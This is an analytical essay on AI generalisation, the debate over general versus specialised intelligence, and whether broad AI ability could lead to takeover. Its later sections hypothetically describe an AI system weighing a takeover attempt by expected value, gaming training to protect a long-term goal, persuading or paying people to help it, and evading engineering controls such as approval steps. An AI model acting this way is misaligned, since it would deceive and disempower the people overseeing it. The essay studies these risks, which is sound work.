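Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, reaches the opposite conclusion to Soares in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His main reason is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Most people can tell that a famine is bad, but very few could end one. Children know what they want long before they can get it. Developers often train a "reward model" to score an AI system's answers, and it can work well even as a small addition to a much larger model. A judge can also be cautious and treat anything unfamiliar as bad, whereas a system that has to act in an uncertain world can't succeed through caution alone.

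Millidge concedes that a system trained to maximise its score from a weaker reward model may find bad answers that the reward model scores highly. He also admits that he doesn't fully understand how to make a system act on the values it has learned. Soares worries mostly about this second problem. He expects advanced AI to answer moral questions well but doubts that it will care about the answers.

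*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives an example of why skills might hold up better than goals. Suppose a quirk in the training data has taught a model that logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When the model uses a wrong logarithm to design a bridge, the calculations stop making sense and it can track down the error. Suppose training has also given the model a slight desire to make people dependent on it. No calculation will fail because of this desire. The model may notice the desire, but it will use its existing values to decide whether to get rid of it.

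Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that the two sides are asking different questions. Millidge's side is asking how widely a preference applies once a system has it. Byrnes, for example, is firmly against making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one, so his preference covers something far beyond his abilities. Soares is asking whether the preference will survive when the system keeps learning by itself and comes up with options its trainers never imagined.

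Byrnes divides this kind of learning into producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. If people do the selecting, they can react to each new option as it appears, and Millidge's optimism seems reasonable. If the AI does everything unsupervised for years, its first trainers' opinions may not cover the choices it later faces. Byrnes expects companies to build such systems and is mostly pessimistic about them.

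There is some evidence that good behaviour learned in some situations can carry over to others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual training with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, it did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests that differed from its training, and significantly worse on three. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of cheating at programming.

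An experiment by Anthropic shows why behaviour in one area can be a poor guide to the values behind it. The researchers taught each model one of two sets of values, then trained all the models on the same examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then applied its own values to unfamiliar choices in fields such as art and transport. The cheese examples fitted both sets of values, so they couldn't determine which set a model would apply in other fields. This supports Soares's claim that training can leave goals undetermined, but the experiment also shows that developers can influence those goals, since the earlier training determined which values each model applied.

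According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Soares predicted in 2022 that alignment scores would improve before a sharp left turn and give people false confidence. The improvement therefore fits his view, but it fits Millidge's at least as well, so it gives little reason to prefer Soares's.

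### From programming to the laboratory

Shared structure between tasks doesn't show how much else each task requires. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals in an environment must have learned to predict how that environment works. The proof recovers the agent's predictions from its choices. In a simplified version, a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. It must choose between two goals: that the door opens more than k times in the next 100 pushes, or that it opens at most k times. A capable robot picks the likelier goal, so it will switch from the first to the second when k is about 70. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) states that the error in the recovered predictions shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for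 goals that need n steps of planning, so halving the error takes goals with four times as many steps. It also extends the result to less general agents and to environments that agents can only partly observe.

The theorem supports the idea that varied goals push a system towards a common body of knowledge, but that knowledge is about the environment in which it pursues those goals. The robot could know everything about its building without knowing anything about cells.

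A model that has become excellent at finding faults in software can trace a wrong total by checking the figures halfway through the program. If they are correct, the fault must be in the second half, and the model can divide that half again. The same method works in a biology laboratory where cells keep dying. The model can replace half of the suspect ingredients, see whether the cells survive, and continue with whichever half contains the harmful one.

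Suppose there are 64 equally likely causes, exactly one of which is the real one, and the laboratory can run one five-day experiment at a time. Repeated halving finds the cause in six experiments, or 30 days, because 2⁶ = 64. Testing the causes one by one takes about 32 experiments on average, or more than five months, so the skill learned from programming saves over four months. But if each experiment gives only a yes or a no, even a perfect reasoner can't average fewer than six experiments. In programming, where a test might take ten seconds, the same six tests would take a minute.

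The model could shorten the work by using existing results. If published papers rule out 56 of the 64 causes, only eight remain and three experiments are enough. Byrnes thinks the scientific literature contains a lot of badly analysed data, and that some scientists learn far more than others from each measurement. He therefore rejects the view, which he attributes to the AI researcher Quintin Pope, that one can measure an AI's progress beyond human knowledge by counting its new experiments and training runs. In the example, better judgement cuts the experiments from 32 to three, but each still takes five days.

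Halving also fails if the true cause isn't on the list. Mycoplasma, a common bacterial contaminant, usually leaves the liquid around the cells clear, so someone who knew only that contamination makes the liquid cloudy would wrongly rule contamination out. A language model has probably read about mycoplasma, but it may not know that this laboratory's incubator runs warm, or what the cells there look like the day before they start to die. It would need to ask the staff or learn from experience.

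AI companies still do a lot of this domain-by-domain work. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how developers clean and rewrite text to teach a model about a particular field, and build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks, such as using a web browser. A typical person has read far less and had far less practice with a computer, yet can generalise to a wider range of tasks. If general thinking skills were enough, developers would have much less reason to build new environments for each kind of work.

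## The case that every intelligence is specialised

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, argue that no intelligence is general, and that a system built for one task will usually beat a system built for many with the same resources. They want researchers to give up generality as a goal and aim for systems that learn new tasks quickly. AI companies still build separate practice environments for each kind of work, as defenders of specialisation would expect.

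### Blind spots

People call human intelligence general for two reasons. An educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a journey, judging distances and following an argument. And a person can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because both rely on a range of tasks taken from what humans do, which humans are bound to cover.

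If nobody can do a task and nobody has ever needed to, it won't be on any list of jobs or school subjects, so we don't notice that we can't do it. Other animals reveal a few of these gaps, such as finding their way by echoes, and computers reveal many more. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess, and that mathematicians once made careers of filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now do far better. Walking, by contrast, is easy for us and hard for machines. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, arguing that the tasks that feel easy are the ones our ancestors needed for survival, whether or not they are simple. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

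These examples are all gaps that people have found, and the argument depends on inferring from them that there are many more. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody knows how many there are or whether they matter. A being with many gaps can also be general in the ordinary sense of the word. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an article by Chen and colleagues, who treat humans as clear examples of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear example of something without it, although the calculator is far better at arithmetic.

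The argument also supports the other side's claim that machines could reach superhuman skill. If evolution left humans with a patchwork of abilities, there is little reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

### LeCun against Hassabis

The best-known clash over this view took place in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, made the remark on a podcast. He said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave chess as one example, because playing it well means exploring a tree of possible moves, and human brains are too slow and have too little memory to explore much of it.

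Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, as Goldfeder and colleagues explain, means acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis made the weaker claim that the basic design of brains and large AI models can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. As for chess, he thought it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

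LeCun answered that the dispute was mostly about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He granted that a brain could in theory carry out any computation, but said that it is extremely inefficient at most of them and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. In a paper two months later, Goldfeder and colleagues were less willing to grant the theoretical point, and added that it wouldn't matter much even if true, because real people have limited memory, time and attention.

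Long multiplication shows what LeCun means by inefficiency. A person with a pencil can multiply two 20-digit numbers, but this takes 400 single-digit multiplications and about as many additions. At two seconds each, that is nearly half an hour, while a laptop needs less than a millionth of a second. Hassabis is therefore right that a person can do the task, but LeCun is also right that people are too slow at it for this to be practical.

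Of Hassabis's two arguments, the remark about inventing chess is harder for LeCun to answer than the appeal to Turing machines. People invented chess, science and aircraft with the brains and time they had, so these inventions are evidence about what humans can do in practice. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to the Turing-machine argument but not to this one. They could have pointed out that no single person can build a 747, which took thousands of specialists who relied on centuries of earlier work.

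### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun and Hassabis both accept the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. LeCun takes it to mean that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of three molecules, A, B and C, bind to a virus. The answer for each is yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. Each set is a function, because it assigns an answer to every molecule. The laboratory tests A and B and finds that both bind, which leaves two possible functions, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no. A learning program that predicts that C will bind is right for one of these and wrong for the other, and so is a program that predicts the opposite. Any other results for A and B would also have left two functions that differ only on C.

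Testing more inputs doesn't help predict the untested ones. If m inputs are still untested, 2ᵐ functions fit the results so far, and exactly half of them output yes for any given untested input. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state the general result that every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right when averaged over all possible yes/no problems.

The average gives every function the same weight, however strange. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this as the weak point in using the theorem against general-purpose learning, because the assumption means past data can't help predict new cases. In real chemistry, past data does help. If A, B and C are nearly identical and the first two bind, a chemist would expect C to bind too.

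Averaged over all possible functions, a program designed for proteins also scores 50%, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a specialised program to a general one. It does show that a learner needs some assumption about the tasks it will meet. A specialised learner can use a narrow assumption, such as "similar molecules behave similarly", while a general learner needs one that holds in many fields.

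Goldblum and colleagues propose that this assumption is simplicity. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Of all sequences of a given length, no more than one in 524,288 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data are very different, and Goldblum and colleagues could greatly compress the labels in most of the datasets they tried.

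They then converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web links into images and gave them to image-recognition networks. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks fitted the correct labels better than random ones, and the researchers could prove that much of this success would carry over to new cases. GPT-3, an early language model, also gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas produce, and larger versions did so more strongly. Even untrained language models with random parameters gave somewhat higher probability to simple sequences.

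These results count against the claim that each field needs its own kind of learner, but they don't show that an image network is the best tool for predicting flight delays. A program designed for that task might do much better, so Goldfeder and colleagues can accept the results and still recommend specialists.

### Counting the functions a system can hold

LeCun's remark about representing a tiny fraction of all functions follows from counting, regardless of how a system learns. An input of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms, and a yes/no function labels each one, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. A system that stores S bits can be in at most 2ˢ states, so it can represent at most 2ˢ functions.

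Take n = 50, which is enough for a picture made of 50 black or white squares. There are 2⁵⁰ such pictures, or about 1.126 × 10¹⁵, and therefore about 2^(1.126 × 10¹⁵) ways to label them. Let S = 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 terabytes, which is about the capacity of a large laptop drive. The share of the functions that this system can represent is at most

2^(10¹³) / 2^(1.126 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2^(−1.116 × 10¹⁵).

For every function the system can represent, the number of functions it cannot represent is about 336 trillion digits long. About 141 terabytes of memory would be enough to store any one of the functions as a complete list of labels, but every extra bit of input doubles the length of the list, so adding memory would help only briefly.

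The calculation is correct and applies to every brain and computer. But almost all the missing functions are patternless, with no description much shorter than the list of a million billion labels. Nobody could state such a task or want it done. In the interview, LeCun also observes that by any measure of complexity almost everything is random, and he concludes that intelligence has to be specialised. But if being specialised only means leaving out the random functions, it excludes nothing that an employer, a scientist or an army would need.

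A better comparison is with tasks that a reasonably short program can do. A one-megabyte program takes up 8 million bits, so the system in the example has room for 1.25 million such programs and, on this comparison, storage is not the obstacle to breadth.

Finding the right program may limit a system's breadth, even when that program is short. A good cipher can label the 50-square pictures according to a secret key. The whole rule would fit on a few pages, but a learner that saw a million labelled pictures would still do no better than a coin toss on the next one. Perfect chess also has a short program, which tries every line of play to the end of the game, but it would take far too long to run. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that even simple-looking planning problems can become impossibly slow to solve in the worst case, so a system that restricts itself to certain goals and surroundings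 can use shortcuts that a planner for every situation can't. These limits on breadth are real, and they come from the data and computation that tasks require, not from the number of functions.

### What specialists gain from a fixed budget

The practical case for specialists is stronger than the mathematical one. If developers had built the best general system for protein design that their budget allowed, they could remove everything it uses only for other tasks and spend the savings on protein design. The result would be at least as good at protein design, and probably better. Training on several tasks can even make a system worse at some of them, when the tasks compete for the same parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues expect an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse than a specialist at each task, unless it develops specialised parts.

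The size of the advantage depends on how much the tasks share. If each of ten tasks needs s units of training in skills common to all ten and p units in skills of its own, ten separate specialists need 10(s + p) units in total, while one general system that learns the common skills once needs s + 10p. With s = 90 and p = 10, the specialists need 1,000 units and the general system 190. With s = 10 and p = 90, the figures are 1,000 and 910. In the first case, a company that needs only one task should still build the specialist, which takes 100 units, but a company that needs two or more should build the general system.

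Some large models already contain something like this arrangement. They send each piece of text to a few of their many groups of parameters, so only part of the model works on it. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this as evidence that even apparently general systems succeed by specialising internally. That describes the engineering fairly, but a customer who buys such a model still gets a single system that does many jobs. How the system divides the work internally makes little difference to someone worried about what it could do.

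The preference for specialists is also compatible with the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with the lesson. They expect that engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but that the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

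### General methods and general products

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is often cited as an example of general AI, and it shows why one should ask exactly what is general about such a system. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one method used for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search uses these numbers to explore the more promising lines of play. The program plays against itself, starting with random moves, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the results of the games.

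The program started with no knowledge of how to play each game except its rules. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest. It also won 90 of 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 60 of 100 Go games against an earlier DeepMind program. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

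But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that people also had to design each game's input and output layers by hand, and that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. So the method worked across three board games, but the capability of each trained network did not generalise from one game to another. The three games are also similar, in that two players take turns, both see the whole board, and the rules determine who has won. This is why Goldfeder and colleagues regard even AlphaZero as a success for methods that exploit the structure of one family of tasks.

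AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, is even more specialised. Its designers chose its architecture and training to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It set a new standard of accuracy, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it as their main example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve. LeCun also says that models that work well for proteins are specialised, though he hopes for more generic scientific models in future.

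Large language models differ from both systems because the same trained network can write a program, summarise a court judgment and suggest a protein. AlphaFold's success shows that in 2021 the quickest way to get excellent predictions of protein structure was to build a system for that purpose, but it doesn't show whether a large language model can do good work on proteins.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

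If specialists are better at each task, a society could have AI for every task without ever building a general system. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out this possibility in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called it comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. AI services can also develop new services.

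Suppose a health ministry wants a vaccine and no existing system can design it. One service would interpret the request and ask the ministry what it needs. Others would suggest ways of building a vaccine-design system, develop it and test it. Once it was running, further services would monitor it, collect users' comments and produce improved versions. No service would need to be able to do all the others' work. In Drexler's view, the services could be generally intelligent as a group even if each one remained limited.

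Drexler separated the ability to learn from the ability to do a job. A perfect learning method would make it possible to learn any given skill, but limits on time, information and resources would prevent any system from learning them all. A finished product also doesn't have to contain the machinery that trained it. A translation service doesn't need the ability to build new AI systems, so its makers can leave that out. Drexler therefore thought people would gain little from a single agent that kept redesigning itself, since a collection of services could improve AI just as well and would be easier to test and control.

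Drexler thus expects AI systems to cover every task without any one system needing to do them all. The difference between such a collection and a single general system is less clear than it looks, though, because a collection that can build any service it lacks is, from the outside, one very capable system.

AI developed differently from what many readers of Drexler expected. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* says his report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. The essay argues that this overlooked foundation models, which developers train once on varied data and then adapt to many uses. Drexler judged the report more favourably four years after it appeared. His *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* found that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were far from anything he had anticipated.

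The systems of 2026 support parts of both verdicts. Fable 5.2 did the planning, research and writing for Mollick's business, which in Drexler's scheme could have been three services from three developers. But Anthropic redirects many biology questions from Fable to less capable models, which is close to Drexler's picture of a service whose owner decides what it may do. Companies sell AI as services with particular tasks and permissions, but the same general model often underlies many of them.

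Drexler had a good reason to expect broad knowledge inside a narrow service: a translator that knew chemistry, history and psychology would make fewer mistakes. The best specialist in translation might therefore know nearly as much as a general system. Drexler argued that this needn't be dangerous if training directed all the knowledge towards translating. A general model in the same role is limited mainly by its instructions and by what its owner lets it use, and changing those is much easier than training a new model.

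### Speed of adaptation, and where the positions meet

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as an alternative goal. A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would judge the system by how quickly it learns new skills. They see no point in testing skills one by one, because the list of possible skills is endless.

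Learning speed is hard to measure because it depends on the resources a system uses. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games. One chip would have needed more than two years to do those 20,000 chip-hours of work. A fair comparison has to fix the computing power, the amount of data and each system's prior knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues recognise the need for realistic limits on resources, but leave open how to decide which tasks are useful enough to count.

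The measure would also tend to reward breadth, because a system that already understands cells, statistics and laboratory equipment will learn vaccine design sooner than one that starts with nothing. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend that systems first acquire generic knowledge by predicting hidden parts of large amounts of unlabelled data, and that they learn a model of how the world responds to actions. In the interview, LeCun describes training one generic model on data from many sources and then adjusting it for a particular experiment. This is close to what the other side means by general skills.

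They disagree more sharply about which systems could adapt like this. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that models which write one word fragment at a time are the right design, because errors build up. If each fragment has a 1% chance of ruining the answer and the model can never recover, an answer of 1,000 fragments has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being right, or about one in 23,000. Language models have since produced long and correct mathematical proofs, which would be almost impossible if both assumptions held. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini programme, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that the models' reasoning keeps getting more general but that they still can't learn from experience. This criticism has held up better, and by the standard of adaptation it identifies a serious weakness.

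LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* finds it odd that he still denies AGI is possible, since such machines would meet most people's definition of it. Another commenter replies that surpassing humans wherever humans are intelligent doesn't make a machine general. Both are right by their own definitions of "general", but the argument about AI's future range requires only that such machines will exist, whether or not they count as general.

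Suppose an adaptable system takes a week to master a new field, and its owner wants it to master fifty. The owner can make fifty copies and give each one a different field. After a week there are fifty specialists, none of them general, that together cover all fifty fields. A defender of the generalisation argument could accept Goldfeder and colleagues' entire case against generality and still expect this outcome.

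The result would be different if adaptation took years, or if people had to do most of it by collecting data and designing the training for each field. Engineers who can rebuild a narrow system for any purpose still control what it can do, but they lose that control if the system notices what it lacks and learns it unaided. Goldfeder and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of system. The speed of adaptation also depends on the field. For example, the copy assigned to vaccines may still be waiting after a week for its first cell cultures to grow.

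## The case that broad ability is not the power to take over

Some sceptics about AI takeover accept nearly everything the other side says about the breadth of AI ability, and doubt only that this breadth would lead to control. Fifty copies of an adaptable system, for example, might master fifty fields in a week and still do whatever their owner asked the following week.

### From capability to power

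The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. More capable AI might gain more power, and more powerful AI might escape human control, so people can intervene at either stage. Those who fear superintelligence usually assume people can't keep capable AI from becoming powerful, and hope alignment will make it use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to increase indefinitely but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

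Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for limiting an AI system's power come from ordinary engineering. A company can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install a "circuit breaker" that stops it when it crosses a set limit. A model that works for a political campaign, for example, could write every advertisement without being able to spend any money. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The campaign's model would still need the treasurer to approve a payment even if it became much more capable.

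Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep such limits in place because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars, where Cruise and Uber took more risks than Waymo and fell behind it. They admit that the market did much less to make social media safe, partly because it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular social harm. A car crash has a known time and place, and the company responsible for the car is easy to identify. If an AI system gained influence gradually, through thousands of small decisions in many organisations, the situation would be more like social media.

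The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their picture of people supervising AI to "superintelligent" systems, because they consider superintelligence incoherent as it is usually conceived. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, and they expect the gap between the two to stay small. Katja Grace makes a similar comparison in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022 who had an image generator.

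Grace also gives reasons why an agent might keep an advantage over a person using tools. There may be no tool that does the same job, an agent can keep the final goal in view at every stage, and a person loses time passing work to and from a tool. That delay hardly matters in a decision that takes a month, but it could decide a cyberattack that is over in minutes.

### How much better than people AI could be

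Grace calls the gap between human performance and the best possible performance "headroom", and gives several reasons why it may be small. People may already be getting most of the value. For example, if today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be, a perfect one would be only about 5% better. Or the task may quickly become too hard for anyone, as weather forecasting does at longer ranges.

The headroom above human performance is probably large where thinking time limits people or where they use inefficient methods. For example, Grace suspects that her intuitions about macroeconomics are really intuitions about water. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but doesn't think this is obvious.

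In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human performance into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). More computing power helps most with the first kind, and Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Both abilities matter for takeover.

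Their reason is that much of the error in these tasks is irreducible. One can see what this means from the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, given everything anyone knows, a candidate has a 60% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 60% and can expect a score of

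0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

A less skilled forecaster who says 70% can expect an error of 0.25, which is barely worse. More thought can't bring the expected error below 0.24, but a private poll that justified a forecast of 90% would lower it to 0.09.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario AI 2027, replies in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He agrees that some forecasting error can't be eliminated but sees no reason for human accuracy to be the limit. Forecasting has improved within living memory. Philip Tetlock's research, which began around 1985, identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts beat individuals. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were already at the limit. Alexander concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen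 example and may have less room for improvement than most fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant a biological limit. Better polls and better training reduce forecasting error, and AI can help people with both. They deny only that forecasting is like chess, where a huge amount of calculation gives the machine a decisive lead. Alexander's history is compatible with their view, since the improvements he lists came from people with better methods. But because AI can help people forecast, it matters which tools the human team may use. A team that may consult the AI can copy its forecast and never lose to it, which would make the prediction impossible to refute. A fair test would allow the team only simple tools, as the original prediction did.

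The evidence on persuasion is even harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a study in which language models tried to change people's beliefs or get them to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so success at this is weak evidence that a model could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Failure to persuade a typical person wouldn't rule out the danger either. If a system talked to a million people and could persuade only one in 10,000 to help it, it would have a hundred helpers. It might not need to persuade them to act against their interests if it could pay them.

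### Data as a limit on prediction

The private poll improved the forecast more than perfect reasoning did. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) generalises this observation to argue against Bostrom's picture of a system that rapidly improves itself. Skills such as hacking and manipulating people depend partly on prediction, so if prediction is hard to improve, these skills will also be hard to improve.

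Benthall models a predictor with Bayes' rule,

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D),

which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. A system could improve its predictions in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations were perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the speed of its hardware. It could start with a better prior, P(H), the probability it gives the hypothesis before seeing any data, but it would need data to know which prior was better. Or it could get better data, which has no fixed upper limit but requires contact with the world.

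Suppose campaign staff think a new slogan is equally likely to win or lose votes. They run a trial that is right 80% of the time, and it indicates that the slogan wins votes. The probability that the slogan works is then 80%. A computer a million times faster would calculate the same 80% from the same result. A second, independent and equally accurate trial with the same result would raise the probability to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

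This argument applies best to a system that improves itself in isolation, and Benthall doesn't consider it decisive even there. The limits on accuracy and speed matter only to a system that is already close to them, and nobody knows how far people or current AI systems are from making the best use of the data they have. Alexander points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, from which a system that learned efficiently might discover a great deal about people. If the supply of data depends on the environment, as Benthall concludes, a capable system also has a reason to seek access to more data.

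### Tasks and contests

Designing a protein to bind to a target is a task with a fixed standard, because a rival laboratory's progress won't make the protein bind any less well. An election is a contest, so a better campaign wins only if the opponent doesn't improve as much.

Chess ratings show the difference. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point.

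A chess player who gains 400 Elo points on an equal opponent can expect to score about 0.91 per game. If the opponent then gains 400 points as well, both can expect 0.5 again, although they now play much better chess. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers while the courts decide much as before, and the public soon learning to ignore much better advertisements.

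Contests also provide one of the better arguments for expecting AI to win. Improvement at a task with a fixed standard eventually stops being worth much, but in a contest even a small lead can be worth a lot while the opponent can't match it. Stopping an AI that gains such a lead therefore depends on someone being able to respond in time. Other AI systems might respond fast enough, but they would help only if they sided with humans, and copies of the model they were guarding against might share its goals.

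People would begin a struggle with AI holding the property, the legal authority, the armies and the power supply, whereas chess players start with equal forces. Grace doubts that greater intelligence would necessarily overcome such advantages. By the estimates Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far short of the power to take over. One objection is that humans are too alike for this comparison to mean much. Grace answers that, in chess at least, the gap between the best and worst human players may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

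The salary figures are still weak evidence about AI. They come from comparing people who each have one body and work about the same number of hours. A system that could run as 100,000 copies could do more work than any single person, however clever each copy was.

### What a takeover would need besides capability

To take over, a system would need a motive, access to the world, resources and enough time, and it would have to overcome people and other AI systems that try to stop it.

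The usual argument that AI systems would have a motive to take over is that power is useful for almost any goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a statistical tendency for systems with very different objectives to do best by keeping their options open and acquiring resources. Extra suppliers can be useful to a system that manages a company's supplies even if power isn't one of its goals, but acquiring them is very different from overthrowing the government. Grace observes that ruling the universe would help with most human goals, including finding romance, but is so difficult that hardly anyone should consider it.

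A system's motive to attempt a takeover depends on its chance of success and on how much it could get without one. Suppose it can get a fraction b of what it wants through ordinary work, while a takeover attempt would get it everything with probability p and nothing otherwise. If it maximises its expected result, it should make the attempt only if p is greater than b. When ordinary work gives it 90% of what it wants, it needs a better than 90% chance of success, but a 6% chance is enough if its goals conflict so badly with ours that ordinary work gives it only 5%. Greater capability raises p, so a system that behaves well while it is weak might have a reason to stop as it becomes more capable.

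The system also has to care about results far enough in the future. A program whose only goal is to win its current chess game has no reason to spend years gathering resources. Developers might avoid training systems to have long-term goals, but a commenter on *AI will change the world but won't take it over* thinks such goals could appear anyway. If a system happened to acquire one during training, it would have a reason to perform well so that training didn't change the goal.

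Access is separate from skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deception and persuasion among the capabilities that could help a system escape control, but treats an "enabling deployment environment" as a further factor. A model that can find weaknesses in software is much less dangerous on a computer with no network connection than in control of a company's servers.

The resources an AI system generates tend to go to its owner. Grace notes that AI systems usually receive no wages, while their owners sell the work and keep the proceeds. AI systems may also lack the legal rights that people use to trade or take part in politics. A model could therefore transform an industry without acquiring any money of its own.

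Some knowledge comes only from doing the job. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast they can improve. The more slowly a system improves, the more chances people have to notice and respond.

People could also lose control to AI that has no hostile motive or secret plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer make the important decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so a company might remain in control of its AI while the public loses control of the company.

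That last case isn't an AI takeover in the usual sense, because people would still be in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that AI could concentrate power even when it works exactly as its operators intend. It adds that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways to correct it would fail. Elections, courts, competitors and engineers able to shut the system down would all have to be too weak to stop it or act too late.

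### Why capability might supply the rest

The best reply to the sceptics is that a capable enough system could acquire most of the missing conditions. It could earn money and use it to buy computers and people's help. It could do useful work until people gave it wider access. Its owner would often have a commercial reason to do so, since an assistant that has to ask permission for everything saves little time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that if a system needed human approval for every action, usually either the human would approve actions without checking them or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor.

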